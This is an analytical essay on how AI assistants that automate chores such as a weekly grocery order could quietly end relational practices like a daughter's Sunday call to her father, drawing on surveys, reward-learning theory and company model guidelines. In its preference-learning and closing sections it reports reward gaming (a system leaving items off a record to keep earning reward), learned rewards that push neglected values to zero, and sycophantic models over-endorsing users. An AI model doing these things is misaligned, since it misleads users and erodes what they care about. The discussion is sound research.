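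*Why Automate This?* (Ray, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared these ratings with the American Time Use Survey and its well-being module. It ranked types of activity by how much people wanted robots to do them, how long Americans spent on them and how people felt while doing them. Time spent had almost no relationship with the wish for a robot (a correlation of 0.03). People were more likely to want a robot for activities that made people less happy (–0.36) or caused more pain (0.30). They also tended to want one for less meaningful activities, but that link was weaker (–0.21) and could be due to chance.

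Of the household activities compared, cooking was the one Americans least wanted a robot to do, even though they spend the most time on preparing food and drink. They were much more willing to hand over the cleaning up. This fits what DeVault and Miller found about cooking as a way of caring for particular people, but people may also simply like cooking or have doubts about a robot's food. The survey recorded only ratings, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

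Ray and colleagues also found that men ranked laundry and sewing higher for automation than women did, while women ranked repairs and lawn care higher. Each group was more interested in automating the chores it spent less time on. A man who wants a robot to do the laundry may therefore be talking about work his wife does, and we can't infer from his answer whether she wants to keep doing it.

Enjoyment matters in paid work too. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers rated only tasks they knew, and the survey prompted them to consider whether they enjoyed a task and whether they feared for their job. They leaned towards automation for 46.1% of tasks. The more they enjoyed a task, the less they wanted AI to take it over, though the correlation was modest (–0.28). Those who wanted automation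 most often said it would free up time for more valuable work.

### Tasks that involve other people

The robot survey can't show whether people would rather keep tasks they do with others. Before anyone rated the activities, Li and colleagues removed those that involved other people or live animals, because their simulator couldn't handle them. Their list still included cooking, but it excluded asking for a raise and couldn't include a conversation with the person eating. Removing these activities was reasonable for testing robots, but it took out many of those in which a relationship is most obviously at stake.

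An earlier survey by Lubars and Tan (2019), *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, did include such tasks. Its 100 tasks included buying groceries, reading a bedtime story to one's child and writing a birthday card to one's mother. Lubars and Tan proposed that people decide whether to delegate a task based on their motivation to do it, its difficulty, its risks and their trust in the AI. In the version about personal tasks, each participant considered one task and chose one of four arrangements, from doing it entirely alone (1) to leaving it entirely to AI (4).

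Trust in the AI's ability had the strongest link with willingness to delegate (0.52). People were less willing to delegate tasks they thought required social skills (–0.30). They were only slightly less willing to delegate tasks they found fun, interesting or meaningful (–0.10), and this link was no longer statistically significant once Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of relationships they tested.

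| Task | Preferred arrangement (1 to 4) | Motivation to do it (1 to 5) | Trust in AI's ability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading bedtime stories to your child | 1.8 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Deciding whom to hire | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Scheduling an important business meeting | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

Lubars and Tan compare the bedtime story with the business meeting and suggest that motivation explains the difference in people's willingness to delegate them. The hiring decision, which they discuss separately, complicates this explanation. People were just as reluctant to delegate it as the story, but they had little wish to make it themselves and little trust in the AI. Better software might change their minds about hiring but would not necessarily change a parent's mind about the story. Only about five people rated each task, which is too few to establish that the reasons for reluctance differ, though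 the averages can illustrate it.

The same doubt affects the result for social skills. In 2019, people had good reason to think that AI would be bad at anything social, and Lubars and Tan found that they trusted it less with such tasks. If poor ability was the main objection, it should have weakened as AI improved, but better AI would make less difference if people wanted to deal with each other.

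Shao and colleagues found that interpersonal communication was characteristic of the tasks for which workers thought human involvement was essential. But they had asked workers how much collaboration a task would need to be done effectively. A nurse might say that a patient needs a human to explain a diagnosis clearly, or that the patient deserves one, and only the first reason is about effectiveness. When workers described how they imagined using AI, 28.0% expressed worries or negative feelings, and 16.3% of those mentioned AI's lack of human qualities. That is less than 5% of the whole sample, although others may have cared about this without saying so.

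### Personal fulfilment and other people's well-being

Wheeler and colleagues come closest to testing whether people consider what others would lose. For each task, participants rated how much they would worry about losing excitement or fulfilment in their own lives if AI could do all of it. They also rated how much the task influenced the well-being of people they cared about. The researchers then estimated how each rating related to desired automation, holding the other ratings constant.

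Each one-point increase in worry about fulfilment went with a fall of 0.077 points in desired automation (p < .001). The same increase in a task's influence on loved ones went with a fall of only 0.019 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = .388). Trust in the AI mattered far more, with a rise of 0.473 points for each one-point increase. Going from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" about fulfilment would therefore lower desired automation by about 0.3 points on the five-step scale, while going from no trust to complete trust would raise it by about 1.9.

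People may want to protect what others get out of a task, as well as what they get out of it themselves, even when they would hand the task to AI. A daughter who orders groceries for her father might say that she wouldn't miss doing it, that it matters a great deal to his well-being, and that she would like AI to do the whole thing. She could give all three answers because she wants him to eat well.

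Some of the 45 tasks clearly show that good help can serve the recipient. Checking the house for gas leaks matters a great deal to a family, which is a good reason to let a reliable machine do it. Other people may have seen no harm in delegating a task because there was none. For example, people don't feel neglected when software cancels a streaming subscription.

Some participants may not have thought about the recipient, and the survey gave them little reason to. Those who wanted little or no automation could choose from eight reasons, such as enjoying the task or finding it too personal. None of these reasons was that someone else would miss having them do it, although participants could write in their own. But indifference to the recipient is unlikely to explain everything, since people who imagined using AI to write to loved ones felt guilty about it.

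These attitudes could also cancel out. A mother might want more automation for gas leaks and less for a message to an upset friend, in both cases because the task matters to someone she loves. Wheeler and colleagues estimated one average relationship across all nine areas and did not test whether it differed from area to area. The estimate also holds trust constant. If a father distrusts AI with anything that affects his children, his reluctance may appear in the model as an effect of distrust rather than of concern for them.

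The model also adjusts for the area of life and the particular scenario, so it mostly compares answers about the same task. In that comparison, people who think a task matters more to their loved ones are not clearly less willing to delegate it. This doesn't show whether people are generally more protective of tasks that affect others. People wanted the least automation in emotional support, for example, but the adjustment removes differences between areas.

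The two results are also closer than their p-values suggest. The estimates differ by 0.058, and each has a standard error of 0.022. If their errors are independent, then:

standard error of the difference ≈ √(0.022² + 0.022²) ≈ 0.031

A difference of that size would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the true effects were equal. The survey gives good evidence that worry about fulfilment matters a little, but only weak evidence that it matters more than the effect on loved ones.

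The difference in wording is a bigger problem. The fulfilment question asks what would happen to the participant's life if AI took over the task. The other question asks only whether the task affects loved ones, not whether they would be worse off if AI did it. The fulfilment answers may even include some relational goods. If the daughter said her life would be emptier without the Sunday call, her answer would cover her side of the relationship but not her father's.

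### From imagined tasks to real ones

Stated preferences help show what people already know they value. If someone says she wants to write her own stories or cook her own dinner, a designer has a good reason not to take that work away. The answers are less reliable as predictions. Wheeler and colleagues asked people who had never done a task to answer hypothetically, and nobody in the study used an AI agent for any of the tasks. Most participants also had a positive view of AI, and more than half used it at least daily.

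People's answers may change with experience. Participants who had used AI for a task wanted more of it automated. They may have found that they didn't miss doing it, or the people who were keenest to give it up may have tried AI first. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) found that within a single session, the odds that participants would choose a higher level of delegation rose by 22% with each successive task. They may have been growing more comfortable with the AI or just getting tired. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) reports that people have become more willing to delegate as AI has improved, so answers from 2019 or even early 2025 may be out of date.

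How people use AI is also an imperfect check on what they say they want. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the chatbot Claude's usage in December 2024 and January 2025. This doesn't show that the workers were wrong about what they wanted, because some of those occupations may employ few people, and a chatbot at that time couldn't do many of the tasks on its own.

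People can probably say whether they would mind if AI ordered the groceries this week, but even an accurate prediction would cover only part of the question. A daughter who calls her father for his grocery list would find it harder to foresee that the calls will stop by spring, especially if the survey describes the task as shopping. A better survey would describe the whole arrangement, including the conversation, and ask the daughter and her father the same questions separately. He might want her to keep calling for the list, or he might say that he has been asking for things he doesn't need so that she would have a reason to call.

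## What would preference learning need in order to capture these goods?

A researcher can ask the daughter and her father what the Sunday call is worth to them, but an assistant more often has to infer this from what the daughter does. It can fail because its reward function, the numerical score it learns and then tries to raise, cannot represent the call's value, or because her behaviour fits several explanations about equally well. Designers know how to fix the first problem in simple cases. The second is harder, and more data of the usual kind does little to solve it.

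### Learning a reward from choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options. They assume that people usually pick the option with the highest reward but sometimes don't. The softmax formula, also called Boltzmann rationality, makes this precise. The probability that someone chooses option c is:

P(c) = exp(β × reward of c) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options)

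The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always picking the better option. If β is 1 and one of two options is better by 3 points, she picks it about 95% of the time.

The system starts by assigning a probability to each possible reward function. After each choice, it raises the probability of the reward functions that made the choice likely and lowers the others. It therefore learns from a choice only if the reward functions predict different behaviour.

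Ratings and corrections fit the same scheme. Jeon and colleagues treat a thumbs-up as a choice between what the system did and what the person had expected it to do, and an instruction as a choice from everything the person could have said. The scheme's weakness is that the system often has to guess which options the person was choosing between. When the daughter accepts a grocery order, she may have compared it with ringing her father, or only with having no groceries delivered.

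In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chat assistants, the ratings often come from hired annotators rather than the eventual user. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that annotators mostly judge whether a response is good of its kind, for instance whether it follows the instructions. An annotator who saw the daughter's request and the finished order would probably rate the response a success.

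### Rewards that depend only on the result

Suppose the reward depends only on how things stand at the end of the day. On one Sunday, the daughter rings her father, asks what he needs and places the order. On another, the assistant looks up his past purchases and places the same order. Both days end with the right food in his kitchen, so every reward function of this type gives them the same reward, and no amount of training data can teach the system to prefer one day to the other.

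A designer can work around this by adding facts to the description of the final state, such as whether his daughter has called him this week. The description has to name her, because "someone has called him" would give a volunteer's call the same score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that rewarding states works only if each state already includes all the relevant history. Someone therefore has to suspect that the daughter's call matters before the system can learn how much it matters.

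The system could instead earn a reward for each step, including the call. Most reinforcement learning uses rewards like this, called Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and the action taken in it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks.

To adapt one of their examples, suppose a family wants the daughter to ring at least once each weekend and doesn't mind whether she does so on Saturday, Sunday or both. These three patterns should tie for the best score. If ringing on both days ties with ringing only on Saturday, the Sunday call must add nothing. By the same reasoning, the Saturday call must add nothing either, so a weekend with no calls gets the same score as the others. The designer could award points for every call, but the system would then prefer two calls to one, which the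 family does not.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes this type of problem, in which the value of an action depends on behaviour elsewhere. Such cases are common in relationships. Whether a son ought to ring today may depend on whether his sister rang yesterday, or on what he promised at Christmas.

### The Sunday call in numbers

The example that follows is constructed, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the daughter's utility for a Sunday is:

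utility = 10 × (share of groceries right) – 0.1 × minutes + v × (1 if she calls, 0 if she doesn't)

Here v is what the call is worth to her apart from the shopping list. A silent order takes 2 minutes, and a call followed by an order takes 32. The assistant has a good record of her father's purchases, so the groceries are right either way. If v is 6:

call and order: 10 – 3.2 + 6 = 12.8

silent order: 10 – 0.2 = 9.8

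She is better off calling. A learner whose reward function omits the value of the call scores calling at 6.8 and not calling at 9.8, so it drops the call, even though its estimates for the groceries and her time are correct. Each week it records a gain of 3 points when she has lost 3 by her own standards.

The 30 extra minutes subtract 3 points, so calling is worthwhile whenever v is above 3. The assistant only has to find out whether the call is worth the extra half hour to her, not exactly how much she values her father's company.

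Averaging over many users could easily mislead a preference-learning system. If v is 6 for half of all daughters and 0 for the other half, the average is exactly 3, and the system has no reason to prefer either option for anyone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues on similar grounds that averaging discards differences in people's values and circumstances that a helpful system needs to account for.

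### Why her past calls are weak evidence

The daughter may have rung her father every Sunday for years only because she didn't know what he needed, so her calls don't necessarily show that she values them. Suppose that an order placed without calling him for his list gets only 40% of the groceries right.

| Situation | What she does | Utility if v = 0 | Utility if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know the list | Orders silently | 3.8 | 3.8 |
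| She doesn't know the list | Calls and orders | 6.8 | 12.8 |
| She already knows the list | Orders silently | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| She already knows the list | Calls and orders | 6.8 | 12.8 |

When she doesn't know the list, calling is the better choice whether v is 0 or 6. With β set to 1, she calls 95.26% of the time if v is 0 and 99.99% of the time if v is 6. Ten such weeks, with a call in every one, change the odds that v is 6 rather than 0 by a factor of:

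(0.9999 ÷ 0.9526)¹⁰ ≈ 1.6

Now suppose that one week her father has already emailed the list and she rings anyway. She would do this 95.26% of the time if v were 6 but only 4.74% of the time if v were 0, so this single call multiplies the odds by:

0.9526 ÷ 0.0474 ≈ 20

If the learner started with even odds, the ten ordinary calls alone would make it 62% sure that she values the call, and the one unnecessary call alone would make it 95% sure. It would need about 62 ordinary Sundays to reach 95%.

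These figures depend on how consistent she is. If β is 0.5, ten ordinary weeks multiply the odds by 6.7, and one unnecessary call multiplies them by only 4.5. A less consistent woman who rang only for the list would sometimes skip the call, so never skipping it is stronger evidence that she values more than the list. Even then, one unnecessary call provides as much evidence as about eight ordinary ones. If she always chose the better option, the learner would learn nothing about v from ordinary weeks, however many it observed.

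The same arithmetic can count against the call. If she accepts a silent order when the assistant has the list, a learner that assumes she considered ringing will divide the odds by 20. But perhaps ringing never occurred to her, and she was only deciding whether to accept the order. She would then accept under either value of v, so the odds should not change. An assistant that wrongly assumes she considered ringing could become confident within weeks that she doesn't care about talking to her father.

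### Finding situations that separate the explanations

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes this problem from a harmless one, in which a system can never tell whether someone counts her rewards in dollars or cents, but she behaves the same either way. But the two explanations of the call predict different behaviour once someone else supplies the list. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that for several common types of data, more than one reward function can fit equally well even with unlimited data.

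Observing someone in different situations helps a preference learner more than observing them repeatedly in the same one. Amin and Singh prove that a learner that can choose these situations needs only a few to recover the person's reward function as fully as theory allows. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), two different environments are typically enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar result for people who share goals but face different circumstances.

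The weeks with and without her father's list are two such environments for the daughter. Her first weeks with the assistant could provide the same contrast, because she no longer has to ring for the list. The assistant would learn from those weeks only if it could see whether she still rang. The results also assume that what she wants stays the same throughout.

A learner that predicts familiar behaviour well may still have the wrong explanation for it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward function for a simulated robot that spoon-feeds a patient, using 52,326 comparisons between pairs of attempts. The learned reward function predicted 97.6% of new comparisons correctly, but a robot trained to maximise it succeeded in only 60% of its attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true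 reward. In nearly all the examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Similarly, a model that assigns value only to groceries could correctly predict every Sunday call the daughter made before she had an assistant.

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in language models. They showed nine models a series of choices by an invented user who always preferred, for example, options that avoided harm and used formal language. They then put the value and the style in different options and had the models predict which the user would choose. The models predicted the value only 30% of the time. Telling them to look for the deeper value helped, but they still chose it less than half the time.

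The result shows which explanation the models favored when the evidence was ambiguous. They weren't overlooking evidence, since the earlier choices fit both explanations, and newer models may favor a different one. The daughter's history is ambiguous in the same way, because whenever she talked to her father, she also got his list.

### What happens when a reward leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a robot acting for a person who values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The robot maximises a reward that includes only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so past some point it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

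Their first result is that if the robot reaches a stable outcome, every omitted attribute will have fallen to its lowest possible level. If any were higher, the robot could take a little more from it to raise an attribute included in its reward.

Their main theorem is stronger. For any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually pushes the person below it. The theorem requires the following conditions:

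- The person's utility and the use of resources both rise continuously with every attribute.
- For any given level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are a typical reason.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- The robot maximises its fixed reward as far as possible.

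The compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Without it, the robot could maximise some incomplete reward while the person's utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. A system that balanced them would score 5 on each, for a total of 20. One that maximised only revenue and engagement quality would score about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1. This is worse but not catastrophic, because the neglected attributes can't fall below zero in this version.

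A household only partly meets the conditions. The call takes half an hour, so the trade-off is real. Diminishing returns are plausible too, because perfect groceries and a few more free minutes would hardly make up for never speaking to one's father. But the number of calls can't fall below zero, so the daughter in the constructed example loses at most 3 points a week. She may lose more in real life if the two become estranged or nobody notices that her father is ill.

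The other differences are mostly reassuring. In the model, the person can change the world only through the robot, but the daughter can pick up the phone or change the assistant's instructions. An assistant that places one order a week isn't rearranging her life to save every possible minute, although one that decided for itself which tasks to take over would come closer to that.

The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect unlimited harm from a shopping assistant. The first result applies better. If nothing in the reward refers to the calls and nobody steps in, the calls are likely to stop. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, regular users saw other people more when they gave up AI, which suggests that people don't reliably step in, though the effects were small.

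### Scoring whole histories

A designer can capture rules such as "at least once a weekend" by scoring the whole sequence of events instead of each step. A system could then represent turn-taking between siblings, or a promise made in March and kept in June. The difficulty is the number of possible histories. If the daughter either rings or doesn't ring each week, a year has 2⁵² possible patterns, about 4.5 quadrillion, and she will live through only one. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to learn rewards based on unrestricted histories.

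The learner can also have too much freedom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that an unrestricted utility function could give the top score to exactly what the daughter did, which would fit her past perfectly but offer no guidance about next Sunday. They suggest more compact methods, such as reward machines, which store only a few relevant facts about the past. For example, one could store whether the daughter has spoken to her father in the last seven days.

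Robotics researchers already train systems on preferences about how to do a task. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a set of tests for robots that handle objects, includes 37 individual preferences, such as constraints on how the robot moves while putting a mug on a table. The robot has to respect the preference and still finish the task, which is progress beyond rewarding only the result. But a preference about how a robot moves doesn't cover whether the robot should do the job, and the daughter may want to do part of it herself.

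A richer reward can also credit the wrong part of the history. The Sunday call is both a means of getting the list and an end in itself. If the system learns to reward the moment when she asks her father what he needs, it could earn more by leaving items off his record so that she always has something to ask. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows mathematically that even slightly confusing means with ends can cause severe misalignment. In its main example, a system that gets a small reward for a preparatory step stays at that step indefinitely. Reaching the real goal would earn it a large reward, but it would then spend so long in another state that its average reward would be lower.

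### Asking a well-chosen question

The assistant could avoid much of this guesswork by asking the daughter to compare two Sundays on which her father gets exactly the right food, one with a call and one without. The food is the same, so her answer has to be about the call and the time it takes. In the constructed example, this answer would be as informative as the week when she rang without needing the list.

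*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives a more technical reason to compare histories with the same ending. When people judge part of a sequence of events, they also consider what they expect to happen next, and they may be wrong. If both histories end in the same state, those expectations cancel out, and the system learns faster. But two Sundays with the same groceries may not end in the same state. If the call keeps the daughter and her father close, its effects continue into the following week, and a comparison that assumes identical endings leaves them out.

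A system also has to know what to ask about. *PrefDisco* (2025) tests whether models can work out which features of an answer matter to a particular user and ask about them in a limited number of exchanges. The same person may want technical language when revising for an exam and plain language at other times. For a grocery order, the obvious questions concern brands, prices and delivery times. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that a system could ask for infinitely many comparisons, so choosing the useful ones requires some theory of what people value. Sociologists have found features of relational chores, such as knowledge of one person and regular contact, that could supply part of that theory.

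Questions also take up the user's time and attention, so the assistant has to judge when asking is worth an interruption.

### Preferences as evidence of values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as the goal at all. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, which a ranking of options doesn't record. For example, a system with a record that the daughter calls her father to hear how he is could work out what to do when he moves in with her brother, which it couldn't do from her preference for calling alone.

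They also doubt that every value fits on one scale. The daughter may be unable to rank an evening's rest above or below a talk with her father, or to call the two equally good. In that case, v has no true value for the assistant to find. They propose modelling a decision in stages. The person first judges each option by separate standards, such as cost, effort and closeness, then weighs these against each other where she can, and then decides. A learner built this way could keep contact as a separate consideration even when its weight was uncertain.

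Zhi-Xuan and colleagues nevertheless give buying groceries as an example of a task where a single numerical reward is usually good enough. They reason that people can easily trade quality against cost in such a narrow setting, and that a limited system will do little damage elsewhere. They are surely right about most grocery orders, but the Sunday order also affects something besides the shopping.

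Edelman and colleagues add that choices reflect habit, addiction and social pressure as well as values. Someone who puts her career before her relationships behaves the same way whether she is ambitious or afraid of her boss. They also argue that some practices are the accepted way of expressing an attitude, as applause expresses appreciation. Ringing on Sunday may be how this family shows that it cares. A model that treats the call as one of several ways to produce a feeling of closeness would not capture what the call expresses.

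One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which record what people care about, why they care and how their values relate to shared norms. In one method, an AI system interviews people about what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. It keeps what matters to the person for its own sake and discards what matters only as a means to something else. A daughter who rings her father might say that she listens for whether he sounds pleased to hear from her. That would be much more useful to an assistant than a record that she rang 50 times.

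Such methods aim at reflective endorsement, or what a person would approve of after thinking it over. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe deep values similarly, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of things people want to want. When the daughter is tired on a Sunday, she may want to skip the call but still want to be someone who rings her father. An assistant that learns only from what she does on those Sundays will not learn that she wants to be someone who rings him.

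Reflection takes time, and the interviewer can influence the result. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to distinguish the values a user already held from suggestions she merely accepted. A daughter who feels guilty may also endorse a duty that her brother has never had to think about. Edelman and colleagues accept that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

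Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would train general-purpose assistants to meet the standard of a good assistant, and use preferences as information about how to do so. In their account, a good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, leaves hard choices to that person and respects other people's interests. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much free time a Sunday call is worth. They say society will have to decide what the standard requires.

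### Counting the father

So far, v has measured only what the call is worth to the daughter. Suppose she enjoys it a little, so v is 2, and it is worth 5 to her father. Calling gives her 8.8 and ordering silently gives her 9.8, so an assistant that perfectly understood her own interests would order silently. If his 5 points count equally, calling is better, with a total of 13.8 against 9.8. If he dislikes the call and it is worth -3 to him, ordering silently is better, with 9.8 against 5.8.

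Adding utilities in this way has a well-known basis in a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe. Suppose that everyone's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and so do those of the system acting for them. To respect unanimous preferences, the system must then maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this assumes one person's gains can be compared with another's, and the theorem does not supply the weights.

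The sum can also count the father's enjoyment twice, since the daughter's v may already be high because she knows how much he enjoys the call. Designers can instead model her utility as her own enjoyment plus some fraction of his. If she gives his enjoyment half the weight of her own, calling is worth 6.8 + 2 + 2.5 = 11.3 to her, and she calls. But the assistant still has to find out what the call is worth to him. If it assumes zero because he has never told it anything, the total falls back to 8.8 and the assistant drops the call.

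Many systems that adapt to individuals leave other people out from the start. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), for example, describes an assistant that offers help without being asked, represents its user's preferences along five dimensions, and learns from that user's reactions. It supports a single user, so a user's father would be represented only through her preferences and reactions.

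### Protecting what the reward doesn't mention

Another approach is to penalise the assistant for side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its original level, any increase in its reward is a real gain for the person. An assistant could follow this rule by taking over the order only if the daughter went on speaking to her father as often as before.

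To follow this rule, the assistant would have to measure contact even though its reward doesn't include it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult. The rule also preserves arrangements that people would be glad to end. A machine in Tangier that had to keep social life around the public tap unchanged could not have ended the quarrels over water.

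Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting the person revise the reward at regular intervals. After a month without calls, the daughter might care more about hearing from her father than about saving a few more minutes, so she would add the calls to the reward. They prove that rewarding the attributes she currently cares about most leads to improvement, provided the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often she revises the reward. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The method also depends on her noticing what has changed.

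### When habits change what she wants

All these methods become harder to apply if using the assistant changes the daughter's preferences. Suppose that v starts at 6 and falls by 10% after every week without a call. After seven weeks it is 2.9, just below the break-even point of 3. From then on, she prefers the silent order. An assistant that checked its model against her current preferences would find no error, even though it had helped change them.

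*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises standard preference training because it optimises for a snapshot of preferences while people and their circumstances keep changing. Frequent updates would keep the assistant's picture of the daughter current, but would not show whether she had reconsidered the calls or had just got out of the habit.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider aiming for what people would want if they were better informed. This helps if a user stopped ringing her father because she wrongly believed he was busy on Sundays, but not if she knows the facts and simply cares less than she used to. Prioritizing her earlier preferences could keep her in a routine she has outgrown, while prioritizing her present ones rewards the assistant for whatever changes it causes. A designer could at least keep a record of how often she rang before she had an assistant, so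 that she could compare it with how often she rings now and decide for herself.

### The privacy cost

To learn what the call means to the daughter, an assistant would need to know a good deal about her father. *STARK* (2026) shows one way to store such knowledge. It uses a language model to read a user's conversations and build a graph of her preferences, values, goals and constraints. Each entry lists the episodes that support it and whether they ended in success or failure. An entry about the Sunday call might list the week he sounded short of breath or the week they argued about money. The assistant would then be keeping notes on his health and finances, although he has never used it.

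Wheeler and colleagues refer to the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that passing on information is appropriate only if it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it. A father who tells his daughter that he has been dizzy expects her to remember it. He probably doesn't expect it to become evidence in a commercial profile of her preferences. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed potential users and found no clear link between their privacy concerns and how much automation they wanted, after accounting for other factors. But unlike the father, these potential users can weigh the risk against a benefit to themselves.

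The assistant in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* reduces the risk by learning general patterns from simulated users and then adapting to its owner on her device, so developers don't need logs of real people's lives. This protects both father and daughter from the company, but it gives the father no say over what his daughter's phone records about him.

The assistant could also store much less. It needs to know only whether the call is worth half an hour to the daughter, so she could tell it that she rings her father on Sundays to ask what he wants and would like to keep doing so. That instruction contains almost nothing private and would be more useful than years of call records, but she would have to realise that the call was at risk before she thought to give it.

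## Should assistants recognise such tasks, and what should they then do?

An assistant could ask the daughter about the Sunday call before she notices that it is at risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a description of how they want their models to behave. The principles in both allow such a question, though their examples mostly concern other situations.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

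*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which Anthropic uses to train Claude, asks the model to consider five things when someone gives it a task: what the person wants right now, the goal behind the request, standards they haven't mentioned, their right to make their own decisions, and their well-being, including in the long term. The daughter wants groceries right now, and her goal is presumably that her father eats well and feels looked after. The constitution also says that if Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, Claude could mention the call and leave the decision to the daughter.

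Askell and colleagues accept reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for computer code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. Someone who relies on Claude for emotional support should get that support, but Claude should also show that it cares about the person having other good sources of it. The grocery order is a practical task, like the coding example, but it can affect relationships as well as skills. Askell and colleagues' general principles cover it, since they describe fostering isolation as corrosive and encouraging genuine connection as a sign of care. Claude would still have to work out for itself that a shopping list can affect either.

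The father is in a weaker position than his daughter. Claude acts for its "principals", who are Anthropic, the user and the business that deploys the model. Askell and colleagues also want it to care about other people's well-being where relevant. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate to the other side without representing their interests. Unlike the other side in that example, the father isn't in the conversation.

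OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec and revised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Two of the new version's five core values bear on the Sunday call. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes following relevant social norms and attending to the circumstances of those affected, who here include the father.

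OpenAI also addresses requests that people may regret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise considerations and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. If it expects that the user might not endorse a request on reflection, it should check. An order that quietly ends years of phone calls could be such a request, if the model could foresee that effect.

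OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) had a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which dealt with isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. Mowshowitz found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The Sunday call is difficult because the daughter may be glad to be rid of it.

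The companies' experience with more serious problems is of limited help. Anthropic uses a small AI model to scan conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so it can direct people to professional support. A person at risk often writes something that such a model can detect, and someone could die if the model misses it, so many false alarms are tolerable. A grocery order contains no warning signs of this kind. Overlooking a chore's relational value also does much less harm, so false alarms are harder to justify.

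### What researchers propose

Zhao and colleagues don't think people should give up AI, since it has benefits. They want assistants to actively support social interaction, for instance by helping people find common ground in a conversation or helping human teams work better. They also argue that developers should judge an assistant partly by how it affects people's opportunities to connect. Their examples would improve conversations people are already having, but would do little for the daughter, who no longer has a reason to start one.

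*Why agreeable AI could weaken human connection*, a 2026 article by Anne-Marie Slaughter and Avni Patel Thompson in Pearls and Irritations, begins with a scheduling problem. A girl has a football match from 3.30 to 4.30 and a friend's birthday party from 3 to 5. Slaughter and Patel Thompson expect both ChatGPT and Claude to choose the match because her teammates are counting on her. They argue that most people would instead think about their relational values, meaning commitments to others that grow out of identity, experience and culture.

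This example is less convincing than they suggest, because loyalty to teammates is also a commitment to particular people. It becomes more convincing if the birthday child's parents feel slighted, because a friend might then advise an apology, while a chatbot is more likely to say that the choice was fine. Slaughter and Patel Thompson cite three experiments, published in Science, with 2,405 participants and 11 AI models. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than humans did, and a single conversation with a sycophantic model left people less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel.

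Slaughter and Patel Thompson want new benchmarks, or standard tests, that measure how well models reason about relationships. These would be useful for dilemmas that people recognise are about a relationship. But the daughter only asks for groceries, so a model could do well on such a benchmark and still not consider the call.

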